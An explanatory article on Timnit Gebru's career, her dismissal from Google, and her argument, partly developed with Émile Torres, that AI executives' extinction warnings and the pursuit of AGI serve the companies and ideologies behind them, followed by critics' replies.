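# Timnit Gebru and the argument that warnings about AI serve the companies that build it

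## Who Timnit Gebru is and what the dispute is about

Timnit Gebru is an Ethiopian-born computer scientist who studies how artificial intelligence affects people. She founded and directs the independent Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). She is also among the best-known critics of public warnings by heads of AI companies and prominent scientists that AI may surpass human intelligence and could then wipe out humanity. Gebru regards these warnings as promotion when they come from AI executives. In an interview for Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accused Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" while lobbying to police themselves.

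### From circuits to bias in AI

Gebru grew up in Addis Ababa in a family of Eritrean origin. The journalist Simonite (2021) reports in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* that war broke out between Ethiopia and Eritrea when she was 15. She left for Ireland, and the next year the United States admitted her as a refugee. In 2001 she entered Stanford to study electrical engineering, her late father's field, and she later designed audio circuitry at Apple. She began a doctorate at Stanford around 2011 and settled on computer vision, the field of building software that interprets images.

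Her main doctoral project demonstrated what the new methods could do. She and her collaborators hired online contractors, and car experts they found on Craigslist, to label 70,000 cars by make and model. They trained an image-recognition program on these labels and ran it on Google Street View pictures of 200 US cities, where it found 22 million cars. Gebru then compared the cars in each area with census and crime records. Areas with more pickup trucks and Volkswagens tended to have more white residents, areas with more Buicks and Oldsmobiles tended to have more Black residents, and areas with more vans tended to have more crime.

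In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program US courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend, wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black people than for white people. The program's maker disputed the analysis. Gebru began to worry that the crime records in her own data reflected biased policing. Around the same time she started advising Joy Buolamwini, a master's student at MIT who had noticed that some face-detection programs worked less well on Black people. Their 2018 paper *Gender Shades* documented racial and gender gaps in the accuracy of commercial face-analysis software. Gebru also co-founded Black in AI, a nonprofit that supports Black researchers in the field, and worked with colleagues on standard ways to document the data that go into an AI system and the tests developers run on it.

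Gebru formed her view of machine takeover before the warnings of 2023. Simonite quotes her as writing that she was worried about "groupthink, insularity, and arrogance in the AI community," not about machines taking over.

### The break with Google

After a research post at Microsoft, Gebru spent about two years at Google, where she and Margaret Mitchell led an AI ethics team of about a dozen people. By 2020 other Google staff were asking the team what to watch for in large language models, the text-predicting programs behind today's chatbots. Gebru asked the linguist Emily Bender for a paper she could cite. Gebru recalled on the podcast Reimagining the Internet that none existed, so Bender sent an outline for one the next day. The outline became *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a survey of known problems whose title compares a language model to a parrot that repeats speech without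 understanding it.

In late November 2020 Megan Kacholia, a vice-president of engineering, ordered Gebru to retract the paper or remove her name and her Google colleagues' names from it by the day after Thanksgiving. Kacholia sent the objections to Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, and told him to read them aloud but not hand them over. According to Gebru's notes, the unnamed reviewers thought that the paper was too bleak and that Google had engineered its own uses of the technology to avoid the problems. By Simonite's account, the paper had passed internal review and been submitted to a conference before Kacholia's order. Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, later told staff that the work was below standard and that its authors had not followed the approval process.

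Gebru replied with six pages of argument, then offered to remove her name from the paper if Google explained who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open process for future research. Otherwise she would leave, once she had made sure her team could cope. The same day she wrote to an internal mailing list for women, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices". Kacholia rejected the offer the following night. She wrote that the end of Gebru's employment "should happen faster than your email reflects" and that parts of the message to the list were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager.

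Google maintains that Gebru resigned. Gebru says that she was "unequivocally fired" and that she looked for an explanation after she could not log in to her work account. Both descriptions are based on the same emails, in which she named conditions for leaving at some later date. Google took this as a resignation and chose the date itself.

The reasons for Gebru's dismissal are harder to establish. Two weeks afterwards she told MIT Technology Review that she did not think it was only about the paper. In her current Mastodon profile, she attributes it to her writing on the dangers of language models and her efforts to raise awareness of workplace discrimination. By 15 December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 outsiders had signed a petition denouncing the dismissal as research censorship. In February 2021 Google fired Mitchell too, saying that she had broken its code of conduct and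 taken confidential documents. She had been running a script to retrieve her notes on allegedly discriminatory incidents.

The episode explains much of Gebru's distrust of what AI companies say about the risks they create. It is good evidence of how Google treated criticism of a technology it was building into its search engine. It has no bearing on what executives privately believe about the risk of human extinction, which nobody at Google had argued with her about.

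### DAIR, an award and a book

In December 2020, Gebru concluded that companies would not regulate themselves and that researchers needed places to work besides corporations and the US military's research agency. She founded DAIR after leaving Google as an attempt to create such a place. Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026) describes it as a group of academics, activists and engineers who hold that technology should benefit everyone. Gebru cites small organisations as models, such as Te Hiku Media in New Zealand, which builds language-revitalisation tools on its own modest computing cluster. In Scientific American's 2026 interview *Timnit Gebru*, she called her field "corporate-driven and sloppy" and complained that researchers test AI systems on material already used to train them.

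On 30 September 2026 the Stockholm foundation Right Livelihood gave Gebru one of its four annual awards, which the press often calls the "alternative Nobel". The foundation honoured her "for challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence" and for pioneering technology rooted in justice, according to its *2026 Announcement* (2026). ABC News' *Right Livelihood Award honors women taking on autocrats, discrimination and unchecked AI* (2026) reports that the foundation chose the recipients from 200 nominations in 72 countries.

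Simon & Schuster will publish Gebru's book, *Deep Unlearning: The Rise of AI and the Radicalization of a Tech Idealist*, in the United States on 16 February 2027, and Verso will publish the British edition on 2 March. Gebru calls the book a memoir and manifesto.

### What the words mean

A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. For each stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The training software compares these probabilities with what actually follows, then adjusts the numbers inside the model, of which there may be many billions, to make the right answer slightly more likely. It repeats this over a large part of the public internet. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Much of this later work depends on people, some of whom spend their days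 marking outputs as toxic or acceptable. Developers use those labels to build filters or change how the model responds.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. There is no agreed definition or test. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), for instance, uses the term for systems "competitive with humanity's best at almost any task", which is far more than an average person can do. Gebru objects to the whole idea, and said on Reimagining the Internet that she does not know what AGI is and that it sounds to her like "an all-knowing God". Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds humans in nearly every intellectual field.

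An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of human prospects, though in this debate it mostly means extinction. People who take the risk seriously tend to worry about two routes. Someone might use AI to cause a catastrophe, for example by designing a weapon that kills on a vast scale. Or an AI system might pursue aims its makers never intended, and they might no longer be able to stop it. Gebru's own research concerns present harms, meaning those from systems already in use, including discrimination, surveillance, exploited labour and environmental damage.

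### The letters of 2015 and 2023

Three documents come up repeatedly in the dispute, and they differ considerably in who signed them and what the signatories wanted.

The earliest is Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The institute is a nonprofit, founded in 2014, that works to keep powerful technologies from causing large-scale harm. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) announced the letter on 11 January 2015. It was mild and committed its signatories to little. They wrote of "potential pitfalls" but not of extinction, held out the hope of ending disease and poverty, and recommended more research to ensure that AI systems do what people want. They proposed no limits on anyone. More than 70 scientists and safety researchers signed at the start, including all three co-founders of DeepMind (CSER, *Open Letter for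 Robust AI Research*, 2015), and the count later passed 11,000. The signatories include Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Geoffrey Hinton, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued for years that superintelligence could kill everyone.

The Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in late March 2023. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. They asked whether humanity should build "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and said such decisions must not fall to "unelected tech leaders". They also wanted new regulators, independent audits, tracking of large stores of computing power,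 and legal liability for harm that AI causes. The letter's first reference is the Stochastic Parrots paper, but Gebru and her co-authors publicly rejected the letter within days.

Institute staff wrote the letter in consultation with the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among others, and the remaining signatories saw it only when asked to sign. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 names in the first days, including Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI. The total later passed 31,000, though pranksters had added some false names to the early list. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) noted that no executives of the major AI companies backed the letter. Musk's signature invites the most suspicion, since reports soon followed that he was backing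 a competitor to ChatGPT, and a pause by the leading companies would have helped a latecomer.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei of Anthropic among the signatories, together with executives from Microsoft. Meta's leaders did not sign. Most of the other notable signatories are academics, including Hinton, Bengio and professors at Chinese universities. Hinton had left Google earlier that year to talk freely about the dangers of AI.

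The statement contains no pause, rule or deadline, so it obliged its signatories to do nothing. The heads of the leading companies signed it, but not the letter that would have stopped their work for six months. A critic can see a motive in that. An innocent explanation is that hundreds of people can agree most easily on a single sentence with no policy in it.

On the day the statement came out, the Los Angeles Times reported technology writer Alex Kantrowitz's speculation that the campaign might be linked to AI executives' calls for regulation, since social media companies had earlier asked for rules and then helped to write them. The newspaper also cited a March column in which Brian Merchant argued that "apocalyptic doomsaying" about the power of AI helps an executive like Altman market his product.

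### Sincere, useful or true

Merchant's remark is about how the warnings benefit a company. People often hear it as a claim that Altman does not mean what he says, or that there is nothing to fear. Much of the dispute since 2023 has come from confusing three separate questions: whether the warnings are sincere, whether they benefit the companies, and whether they are true.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. An executive can believe in the danger, make money by talking about it, and be mistaken about the technology. Another might repeat the warning only to impress investors and still be right, because a speaker's motives do not change what a machine can do. Hinton gave up a post at Google, which is some evidence that he is sincere, but not that he is correct.

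The evidence for these three questions also differs. The evidence on whether people are sincere is in what they said before they had anything to sell and what they have lost by giving the warning. The evidence on whether the companies gain is in investment, sales and the laws that legislators later wrote. Whether the warnings are true depends on what AI systems can do, how fast they are improving and whether their makers can keep control of them.

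## Gebru's argument that extinction warnings serve AI companies

Gebru has made her case mostly in interviews and short statements, and its earliest part has little to do with marketing. In 2015 OpenAI's founders announced it as a nonprofit that would save humanity from the dangers of AI. Gebru, then a doctoral student, was so angry that she drafted an open letter. She meant it to be anonymous, but a friend told her that everyone would know who had written it. In *Don't Fall for the AI Hype*, a January 2023 episode of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, she said she had objected to the people who had appointed themselves humanity's protectors. She counted "eight white guys, one white woman and one Asian woman", all experts in deep learning, the technique behind most recent AI, plus Musk and the investor Peter Thiel.

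The same year, she asked Musk why he worried so much about AI and suggested that climate change was the existential risk. Musk answered that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could. She recounted the exchange to the writer Gil Duran in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (2026), an episode of his podcast The Nerd Reich.

Musk and Gebru were using the word "existential" differently. For Musk, only the death of everyone counts, so he can rank a small chance of it above the near-certainty that climate change will kill a great many people. Gebru thinks this ranking comes from privilege. She told Duran that billionaires worry about machines, the end of the world, and who will guard their bunkers when money is worthless, because nothing else threatens them. Privilege may explain Musk's answer without making it wrong. The exchange also counts against the view that the warnings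 are only advertising, since Musk wasn't promoting a chatbot when he spoke to Gebru in 2015.

### A god or a devil

In a 2022 essay for WIRED, Gebru criticised the influence of effective altruism on "AI safety". Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and some of the movement's wealthiest donors have spent heavily on preventing an AI catastrophe. In the January 2023 interview, Gebru said that people used to think she was obsessed with a niche group and that she used to roll her eyes at it herself, but that it had become too rich and too loud to ignore.

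Gebru was struck that the people who called AGI the one great threat to humanity were also trying to build it. She paraphrases their position as saying that AGI built the right way is a god, and "if you build it the wrong way, then you build the devil." She regards both claims as hype. Both assume that AGI would have godlike power, so a listener who believes either one has already accepted that the companies are building something that powerful.

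Gebru blamed researchers as well as the companies. Researchers had long named their fields after what they hoped to achieve, as with "neural networks" and "computer vision", a practice she called "aspirational naming". She thinks of "AI" itself as largely a rebranding, and did not describe herself as an AI researcher until the term became fashionable.

Gebru also thought that describing AI as a god or a devil gave companies a legal advantage. She argued that people who think a machine has its own agency ask what it will do next and forget to ask who built and deployed it. Her example was the European Union's AI Act, which legislators were still debating. People who knew the bill had told her about lobbying for exceptions for "general purpose" models, which would include ChatGPT. As she understood it, OpenAI could let the public believe it had built something godlike, add a line telling customers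 not to use it for anything high-risk, and leave those customers liable when it failed. She had already heard of people using chatbots in mental health services and of others who wanted chatbots to argue in the Supreme Court.

### The reply to the pause letter

Two months later the Future of Life Institute cited Gebru's own paper in a letter calling for a pause. She, Bender, Mitchell and the linguist Angelina McMillan-Major replied on 31 March 2023 with DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to help people tell real media from synthetic, and noted that they had proposed these themselves. But they complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the useful parts and steered discussion towards the risks of imagined "powerful digital minds" (quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam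 letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*).

The four called the Future of Life Institute a longtermist organisation. Longtermists hold that protecting the far future is among the most important things anyone can do, and the statement describes that future as including enhanced posthumans, colonies in space and trillions of digital people. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have grouped such beliefs under the acronym TESCREAL. The four thought it dangerous to be distracted by "a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". The pause letter did raise both prospects near its end, where the institute's staff compared AI with other technologies that have "potentially catastrophic effects on society" and then invited readers to "enjoy a long AI summer".

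They also objected to anthropomorphic language, which describes software as if it had a mind or a will. They argued that it leads people to trust what ChatGPT produces and puts responsibility in the wrong place: "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and the exploitation of workers.

Mitchell went further in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, saying that the letter put forward "a narrative on AI that benefits the supporters of FLI". Musk was one of those supporters. His foundation gave the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. That is a good reason to ask whose interests the letter served, but it does not establish that Musk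 shaped the text. The letter is also a poor example of a warning that serves the leading AI companies, because it would have stopped their work.

Gebru was turning her attention to those companies anyway. In May 2023 she compared the boom to a gold rush in which "the people making money are not the ones in the midst of it", and Pringle (2023) used the comparison in the headline *Ousted Google ethics executive sees A.I. as a ‘gold rush’*. In January 2024, in Tech Won’t Save Us' *AI Hype Distracted Us From Real Problems*, she discussed how AI companies had shaped regulation and the technology industry's part in Israel's military campaign in Gaza.

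That April, Gebru discussed AI optimists such as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had published a manifesto in favour of using AI in every possible sphere of life. She and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, did not accept that his position was the opposite of fearing extinction. Hanna observed that such enthusiasts oppose the people who warn of existential risk but share their belief that AI is enormously powerful.

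### The coded message

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and a group of technology executives, including Musk, Amodei and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, signed a set of voluntary safety standards at the White House. Two days later, in a Democracy Now! interview that Truthout republished as Goodman's *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (2026), Gebru complained that the executives advertise superintelligence "instead of discussing faulty, unreliable systems". She said they want to police themselves to avoid liability under existing laws. She called this regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry shapes rules to serve its firms instead of the public.

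She gave her fullest account of the warnings to Duran, in the episode he published on 5 November. He first asked whether the apocalyptic storyline was a marketing scheme. She gave a subtler answer, saying she hears a "coded message" in the warnings: if "we, the good guys, the vanguards of humanity" control the machine, it will bring utopia, but if the public makes the mistake of letting somebody else control it, there will be an apocalypse.

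This reading explains why any company would tell customers that its product might kill them, which the plain charge of hype does not. On Gebru's account, the executives mean that somebody else's product might, which makes the warning a reason to buy from, invest in and listen to the person who gives it.

Gebru thought the companies had been intensifying their rhetoric because OpenAI and Anthropic were approaching share offerings and wanted defence contracts, and that they were now using the same rhetoric as an excuse not to sell shares. She may be right on both counts, but if her theory fits both a company's decision to sell shares and its decision not to, we can't use either decision to test it.

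Duran then suggested that the executives might believe their own story, since they think in apocalyptic terms and like to see themselves as heroes in a final struggle. Gebru did not object, replying, "They want to save the world, right?" Her argument therefore does not depend on the executives lying. An executive who believes that only he can be trusted with a dangerous machine will seek money and power as eagerly as one who is lying, and may well be more persuasive.

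### The argument step by step

Put in order, her claims are these:

1. AI companies sell faulty, unreliable systems as all-knowing and immensely powerful.
2. The promise of utopia and the threat of extinction both assume that power, so an executive who talks about either one is advertising it.
3. The threat carries a condition: AI will be safe if the right people build it, and the right people are the ones giving the warning.
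4. Investors, defence officials and legislators who accept this give those people money, contracts and a say in writing the rules.
5. Meanwhile, regulators and the public worry about a future machine instead of the harms that companies could be held liable for today, and when something goes wrong they blame the machine instead of its makers.

These claims are of different kinds, and a reader can accept some without the others. The claim that the systems are unreliable is about technology, and tests can settle it without considering anyone's motives. Even if it is true, it supports Gebru's argument less than it seems to, because a system can be both unreliable and powerful. Software that fails unpredictably is more dangerous when someone has put it in charge of something important, as Gebru argues about courts and mental health services.

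The argument that a warning doubles as an advertisement is weak on its own, because every warning implies that its subject is powerful. An engineer who reports that a dam could drown a valley also tells people how much water it holds. The argument becomes interesting only if the speaker is selling the dam and buyers respond to the warning.

Gebru's claim that the warnings carry a coded message is partly a claim about motive. Direct evidence for it would be private correspondence, or a pattern of executives giving warnings when they need money and stopping when warnings would hurt them. Gebru has known people in these circles for over a decade, and her sense of them deserves some weight, but her evidence is mostly the timing of the warnings. Her exchange with Musk counts against the claim, because he was giving the warning years before the share offerings and defence contracts that she now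 cites.

Her claims about money, contracts, rules and attention concern effects, so they can be tested without knowing executives' motives. She illustrates the claim about money with the story of Lesan, a startup that builds machine translation for a few Ethiopian and Eritrean languages. Its founder, Asmelash Teka Hadgu, is a fellow at DAIR. Meta's paper *No Language Left Behind*, in Gebru's telling, presented translation among many languages as more or less solved. A potential investor in Lesan asked Hadgu whether he had seen the paper and suggested that his startup was going to die. When Hadgu looked at Meta's data, it was "complete gibberish" for some of the languages, which by Gebru's account have more than 100 million speakers.

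If the story is accurate, a large company's exaggerated claim was enough to threaten a small competitor's funding, whether or not the large company's product worked. Gebru told the story to show that power is becoming centralised, and it does show how that can happen. It also supports her view of AI hype, meaning claims about AI that exceed the evidence and attract money, attention or power. But the investor was frightened by a boast, and nobody in the story warned of extinction, so it leaves open whether predictions of doom affect investors in the same way.

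### What changed between 2022 and 2026

Gebru told Duran, "So to me it's the same old, same old, basically, with more money," which fairly describes her own examples. Her early ones involved donors and nonprofits, and included the effective altruists, OpenAI's founding promise and the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who had been one of the movement's biggest funders. In January 2023 she compared press coverage of ChatGPT with earlier coverage of Theranos, the blood-testing company that turned out to be a fraud. By the autumn of 2026 she was talking about share offerings, defence contracts and data centres.

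Her complaint about the law also changed form. In 2023 companies were asking for exceptions to a European law before legislators had passed it, and in 2026 they were signing voluntary standards beside the US president. Gebru expects that in both cases the maker of a faulty system will not pay for the damage.

Much of the rest of Gebru's argument has not changed. She names Musk and Thiel both in her account of 2015 and in her interview of November 2026, where she adds Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and says that the men who invest heavily in AI have feared it for as long as they have been involved. She refers to the machine god throughout. She also continues to criticize biased data. In August 2026 she explained that the internet, from which companies take their training text, "represents hegemonic views", and that Wikipedia is "overwhelmingly Western and male".

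She has also kept using the word "unreliable", and this consistency is less to her credit. In January 2023 ChatGPT was less than two months old, and the systems of late 2026 can do a great deal that it could not. They still make mistakes, so the word is not false, but whatever evidence supported it in 2023 is out of date. Anyone who now uses the word to dismiss the possibility of dangerous AI has to make the case again.

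### What Gebru proposes instead

Gebru wants governments to enforce the laws they already have, presumably partly because this is faster than writing new ones. In the interview with Tech Won't Save Us, she compared AI regulators to officials who are still arguing about the safety of horse carriages when the industry has moved on to cars, paid off the legislators and rebuilt the cities around roads. Lawmakers she spoke to were still working on face recognition while the companies were working on image generators. A general liability law avoids this delay because it applies to whatever a company sells next.

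Gebru also wants AI developers to follow ordinary engineering practices. *Model Cards*, a documentation paper she worked on with Mitchell and other colleagues, calls for every AI model to come with tests and a stated purpose. She wants the same for data, and thinks a company that has scraped too much text from the internet to know what is in it should not use that text. She said no restaurant could serve a dish and tell the customer that it contained some sugar and some flour and that he would have to work out the rest himself.

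Most of the systems she would like to see are small and built for a particular task by people who know the users. Lesan's translation software is an example. In a 2022 Associated Press interview carried by Fortune (2022), she explained that DAIR's work starts from the places and people most likely to be harmed. Its staff have included a former Amazon delivery driver, who estimated how much Amazon underpays its workers, and a refugee advocate whose experience guides a project on the harms of social media. Gebru admits that such collaboration can be uncomfortable. The advocate likes Bitcoin, having seen refugees use it, but most of her colleagues are sceptical of it.

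Some of the proposals are deliberately speculative. For a DAIR series on possible futures, Gebru and her colleagues asked what an internet for their grandmothers would have looked like. Her own grandmother could not read or write, spoke no English and was paralysed for several years, so no technology company had ever thought of her as a customer. Gebru was still discussing elders in June 2025 with Navaroli (2025) for *Through to Thriving*, a series about better futures for technology. She resents how little time she gets for speculative work. She says that nobody asked the industry to build a god, and that critics with a fraction of its money spend their time dealing with the problems it creates.

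Small translation systems would do a lot of good, but they would not stop a large company from building a large model. Liability makes companies pay after they have hurt someone. This suits discrimination, stolen wages and bad medical advice, and it can make companies more careful beforehand. But it can't remedy extinction, because nobody would be left to sue or to hear the case. Someone who takes that risk seriously will want rules that bind a company before it releases a system, or before it trains one.

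Gebru's engineering standards bind a company before it releases a product, and they are closer to what the pause letter's signatories wanted than you would expect from the hostility between the two camps. She knows they are expensive. She said a team that followed them might spend a year on a product instead of a week, hire extra people to test it, and sometimes decide not to release it.

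## Gebru and Torres on the beliefs behind the pursuit of AGI

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), a paper in the online journal First Monday, Gebru and Torres ask why so many rich and capable people are trying to build AGI. They argue that the goal comes from a family of beliefs about perfecting or surpassing humanity, and that these beliefs descend from the eugenics movement.

In *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026), Torres recalls being an active member of the movement that held these beliefs from 2009 to 2019 and becoming one of the most prolific writers on existential risk. Gebru was an outsider. At a 2023 Truthdig event, *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, she recalled hearing more than ten years earlier that Peter Thiel had given the keynote at an effective altruism conference and said that people who wanted to save the world had to work on AI. The person who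 told her explained that even a minute chance of a superintelligent machine killing everyone outweighed other problems, because so many people might live in the future. Gebru thought this was ridiculous, and many people in her field were laughing at such talk too.

### Seven ideologies and one acronym

The acronym began as a way to save space. Whenever Gebru and Torres named an influential person in their draft, they had to stop and list the movements that person belonged to. They settled on the initials of seven ideologies:

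- Transhumanism is the belief that people should use technology to re-engineer their bodies and minds until they become "posthuman".
- Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement, a libertarian one whose members saw no natural limit to intelligence or lifespan.
- Singularitarianism is the expectation that an AI able to improve itself will set off an "intelligence explosion", after which change will be too fast for people to comprehend.
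- Cosmism, in the modern form that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel set out in 2010, is the hope that posthumans will spread through space and re-engineer the universe itself.
- Rationalism here means the outlook of the community around LessWrong, a website Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Its members try to train themselves out of biased thinking, and many have concluded that AI is among the most important problems in the world.
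- Effective altruism began with calculations about how best to relieve global poverty, before its leaders turned to the far future.
- Longtermism, in its strong form, ranks the far future above nearly anything happening today.

Some of the evidence for linking the seven is biographical. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was an Extropian in the 1990s, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and later helped to found longtermism. His institute at Oxford shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Yudkowsky was also an Extropian, and he founded the Singularity Institute before LessWrong. The term AGI comes from these circles too. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested it for the first book on the subject, which Goertzel co-edited in 2007.

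Gebru and Torres also cite funding as evidence, and Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* collects their figures. Thiel gave the Singularity Institute more than $1.6 million. Demis Hassabis approached Thiel at Thiel's California mansion after the 2010 Singularity Summit and obtained funding for DeepMind. Musk, Thiel, Altman and others pledged $1 billion to OpenAI in 2015, and Open Philanthropy, effective altruism's largest funder, later added $30 million. Anthropic raised $704 million within a year of its founding, $500 million of it from Bankman-Fried's companies. Open Philanthropy also gave $5.16 million to the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement of 2023.

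The groups also share ideas, and longtermists contributed a calculation of the value of preventing extinction. Bostrom estimated that the accessible universe could hold 10^58 digital people. If someone could cut the chance of extinction by one part in 10^36, a trillionth of a trillionth of a trillionth, multiplying the two numbers would give an expected gain of 10^22 lives. That is more than a trillion times the number of people now alive. Anyone who accepts this calculation will rank AI research above malaria nets, even if they think extinction is extremely unlikely.

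Torres describes extropianism and singularitarianism as forms of transhumanism, and cosmism as "transhumanism on steroids", so the first four of the seven belong together. The last three are harder to connect to them. Gebru conceded at the Truthdig event that this half "does not have to be transhumanist", and suggested that a utilitarian urge to maximise something runs through all seven. Torres replied that utilitarianism had been hugely influential, but that a transhumanist, an effective altruist or even a longtermist need not be a utilitarian. By their own account, then, there may be no single belief that everyone in the bundle holds. They have, however, documented well a network of people who know one another and often share funders.

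### The descent from eugenics

Gebru had wanted to write about eugenics from the start, but was surprised by how directly it was connected to the pursuit of AGI. The English scientist Francis Galton argued in 1869 that people inherit their abilities, and in 1883 he coined the word "eugenics" for improving the human stock. A movement followed, which Gebru and Torres call the first wave of eugenics. Its supporters encouraged people they considered fit to have children and tried to prevent others from having them. California sterilised people against their will from 1909 to 1979, and Nazi Germany used California's programme as a template.

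The second wave of eugenics, as Gebru and Torres call it, grew out of genetic engineering and other new technologies late in the twentieth century. Selective breeding takes many generations, but gene editing might change a person's traits in one. Supporters say that individuals should choose such improvements for themselves, a position philosophers call "liberal eugenics". Torres doubts that it would stay liberal in practice.

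The biologist Julian Huxley connects the two waves. He popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, writing that the human species could "transcend itself", and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Gebru and Torres argue that old prejudices survived along with the ambition. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, highlights their point that the community's "obsession with IQ" goes back to the first eugenicists. Gebru and Torres's examples include messages from 1996 in which leading Extropians ranked races by intelligence, and a 2002 paper in which Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures", the fear that less intelligent people are having more children, among the existential risks. They also cite a system for scoring people that the Centre for Effective Altruism tested. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, recalled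 that a candidate with an IQ of 100 would lose points and that only an IQ above 120 could earn them.

Torres has since extended the argument to the whole species. Twentieth-century eugenicists favoured some human groups over others, but Torres thinks the new project threatens all of them. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) discusses an interview in which the columnist Ross Douthat asked Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated at length before saying yes, then said he wanted technology to transform people far more radically than a change of sex does.

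The link through Huxley is solid, but what a biologist believed in 1957 is weaker evidence of a movement's character than what its prominent members said about race and IQ in 1996, or how one of its institutions scored job candidates. Most people condemn the first wave of eugenics because states sterilised people by force, which a couple screening an embryo for a fatal disease is not doing.

### A machine without a specification

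The paper's engineering argument does not depend on any of this history. A bridge designer knows that a bridge has to stay up and sway no more than a set amount under a given load of traffic and wind. The designer can write this down, test the design against it and tell the owner what the bridge will not bear. Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can do the same for a machine meant to do everything. Its makers can't list the situations in which people will use it, so they can't choose a representative set of tests, and a good score is little evidence of how the machine will perform in its next use.

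There is also no agreement on what would count as achieving AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Peter Voss, who says he helped to coin the term, requires only that a computer match the cognitive abilities of "a smart, well-educated human", so a machine could meet his definition without meeting OpenAI's.

Their example of an untestable product is Galactica, a language model that Meta released in 2022 to summarise academic papers, solve mathematical problems "and more". Users soon got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects including crushed glass and antisemitism, and Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days. Gebru's technical reason for preferring small systems with a single task is that products like Galactica cannot be tested.

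Others have reached similar conclusions with little or no mention of Galton. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that the term has mired the field in controversy instead of giving it a shared aim. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* offers some practical support, reporting that institutions that predict crime or child maltreatment still mostly use simple, decades-old statistical methods, partly because testers can't easily anticipate every condition in which a more complex model will operate.

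The same essay's example of inadequate testing poses a difficulty for Gebru and Torres. The example is a hospital program that predicts sepsis, a single, well-defined task, and it seemed highly accurate in its developer's own tests. A narrow scope makes testing possible, but somebody still has to test the product where people will use it.

People who want to build AGI could reply that society already trusts general-purpose workers. Medical schools can't test doctors on every case they will see, so they test a sample, and hospitals supervise how doctors handle the rest. They could also reply that engineers can enclose an unpredictable component in a simpler one that blocks dangerous actions. Both replies have some merit, but the first relies on long experience of how human doctors fail, and the second works best where engineers can say in advance which actions are dangerous, which is much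 easier for a car's brakes than for a program that gives advice on anything.

The bridge comparison comes from a former engineering firm employee who now studies alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the aims its makers intend. In *Are there lessons from high reliability engineering for AGI*, this researcher imagines an AI with the abilities of Jeff Bezos and asks what it is supposed to be doing at any given time. The researcher answers "Nobody knows!" and adds that "the fact that nobody knows is the whole point". This accepts Gebru and Torres's premise almost entirely. People want such a machine because it would work out what to do when they could not, which is also why they can't check in advance that it will act safely. Someone who fears extinction can accept the engineering argument and still fear it.

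### Critics of the label

Most of the objections concern the acronym. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for Asterisk magazine, calls the bundle a "loosely connected group of beliefs" and asks whether the label is informative. *Against Contractionism*, a futurist's article in Mindplex Magazine, is angrier. It calls TESCREAL a "lazy concept" that lets critics take the worst trait of anyone who holds one of the beliefs and attribute it to everyone who holds any of them. In a LessWrong discussion titled *Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym read this*, a commenter guessed that fewer than 20% of technology company employees are transhumanists.

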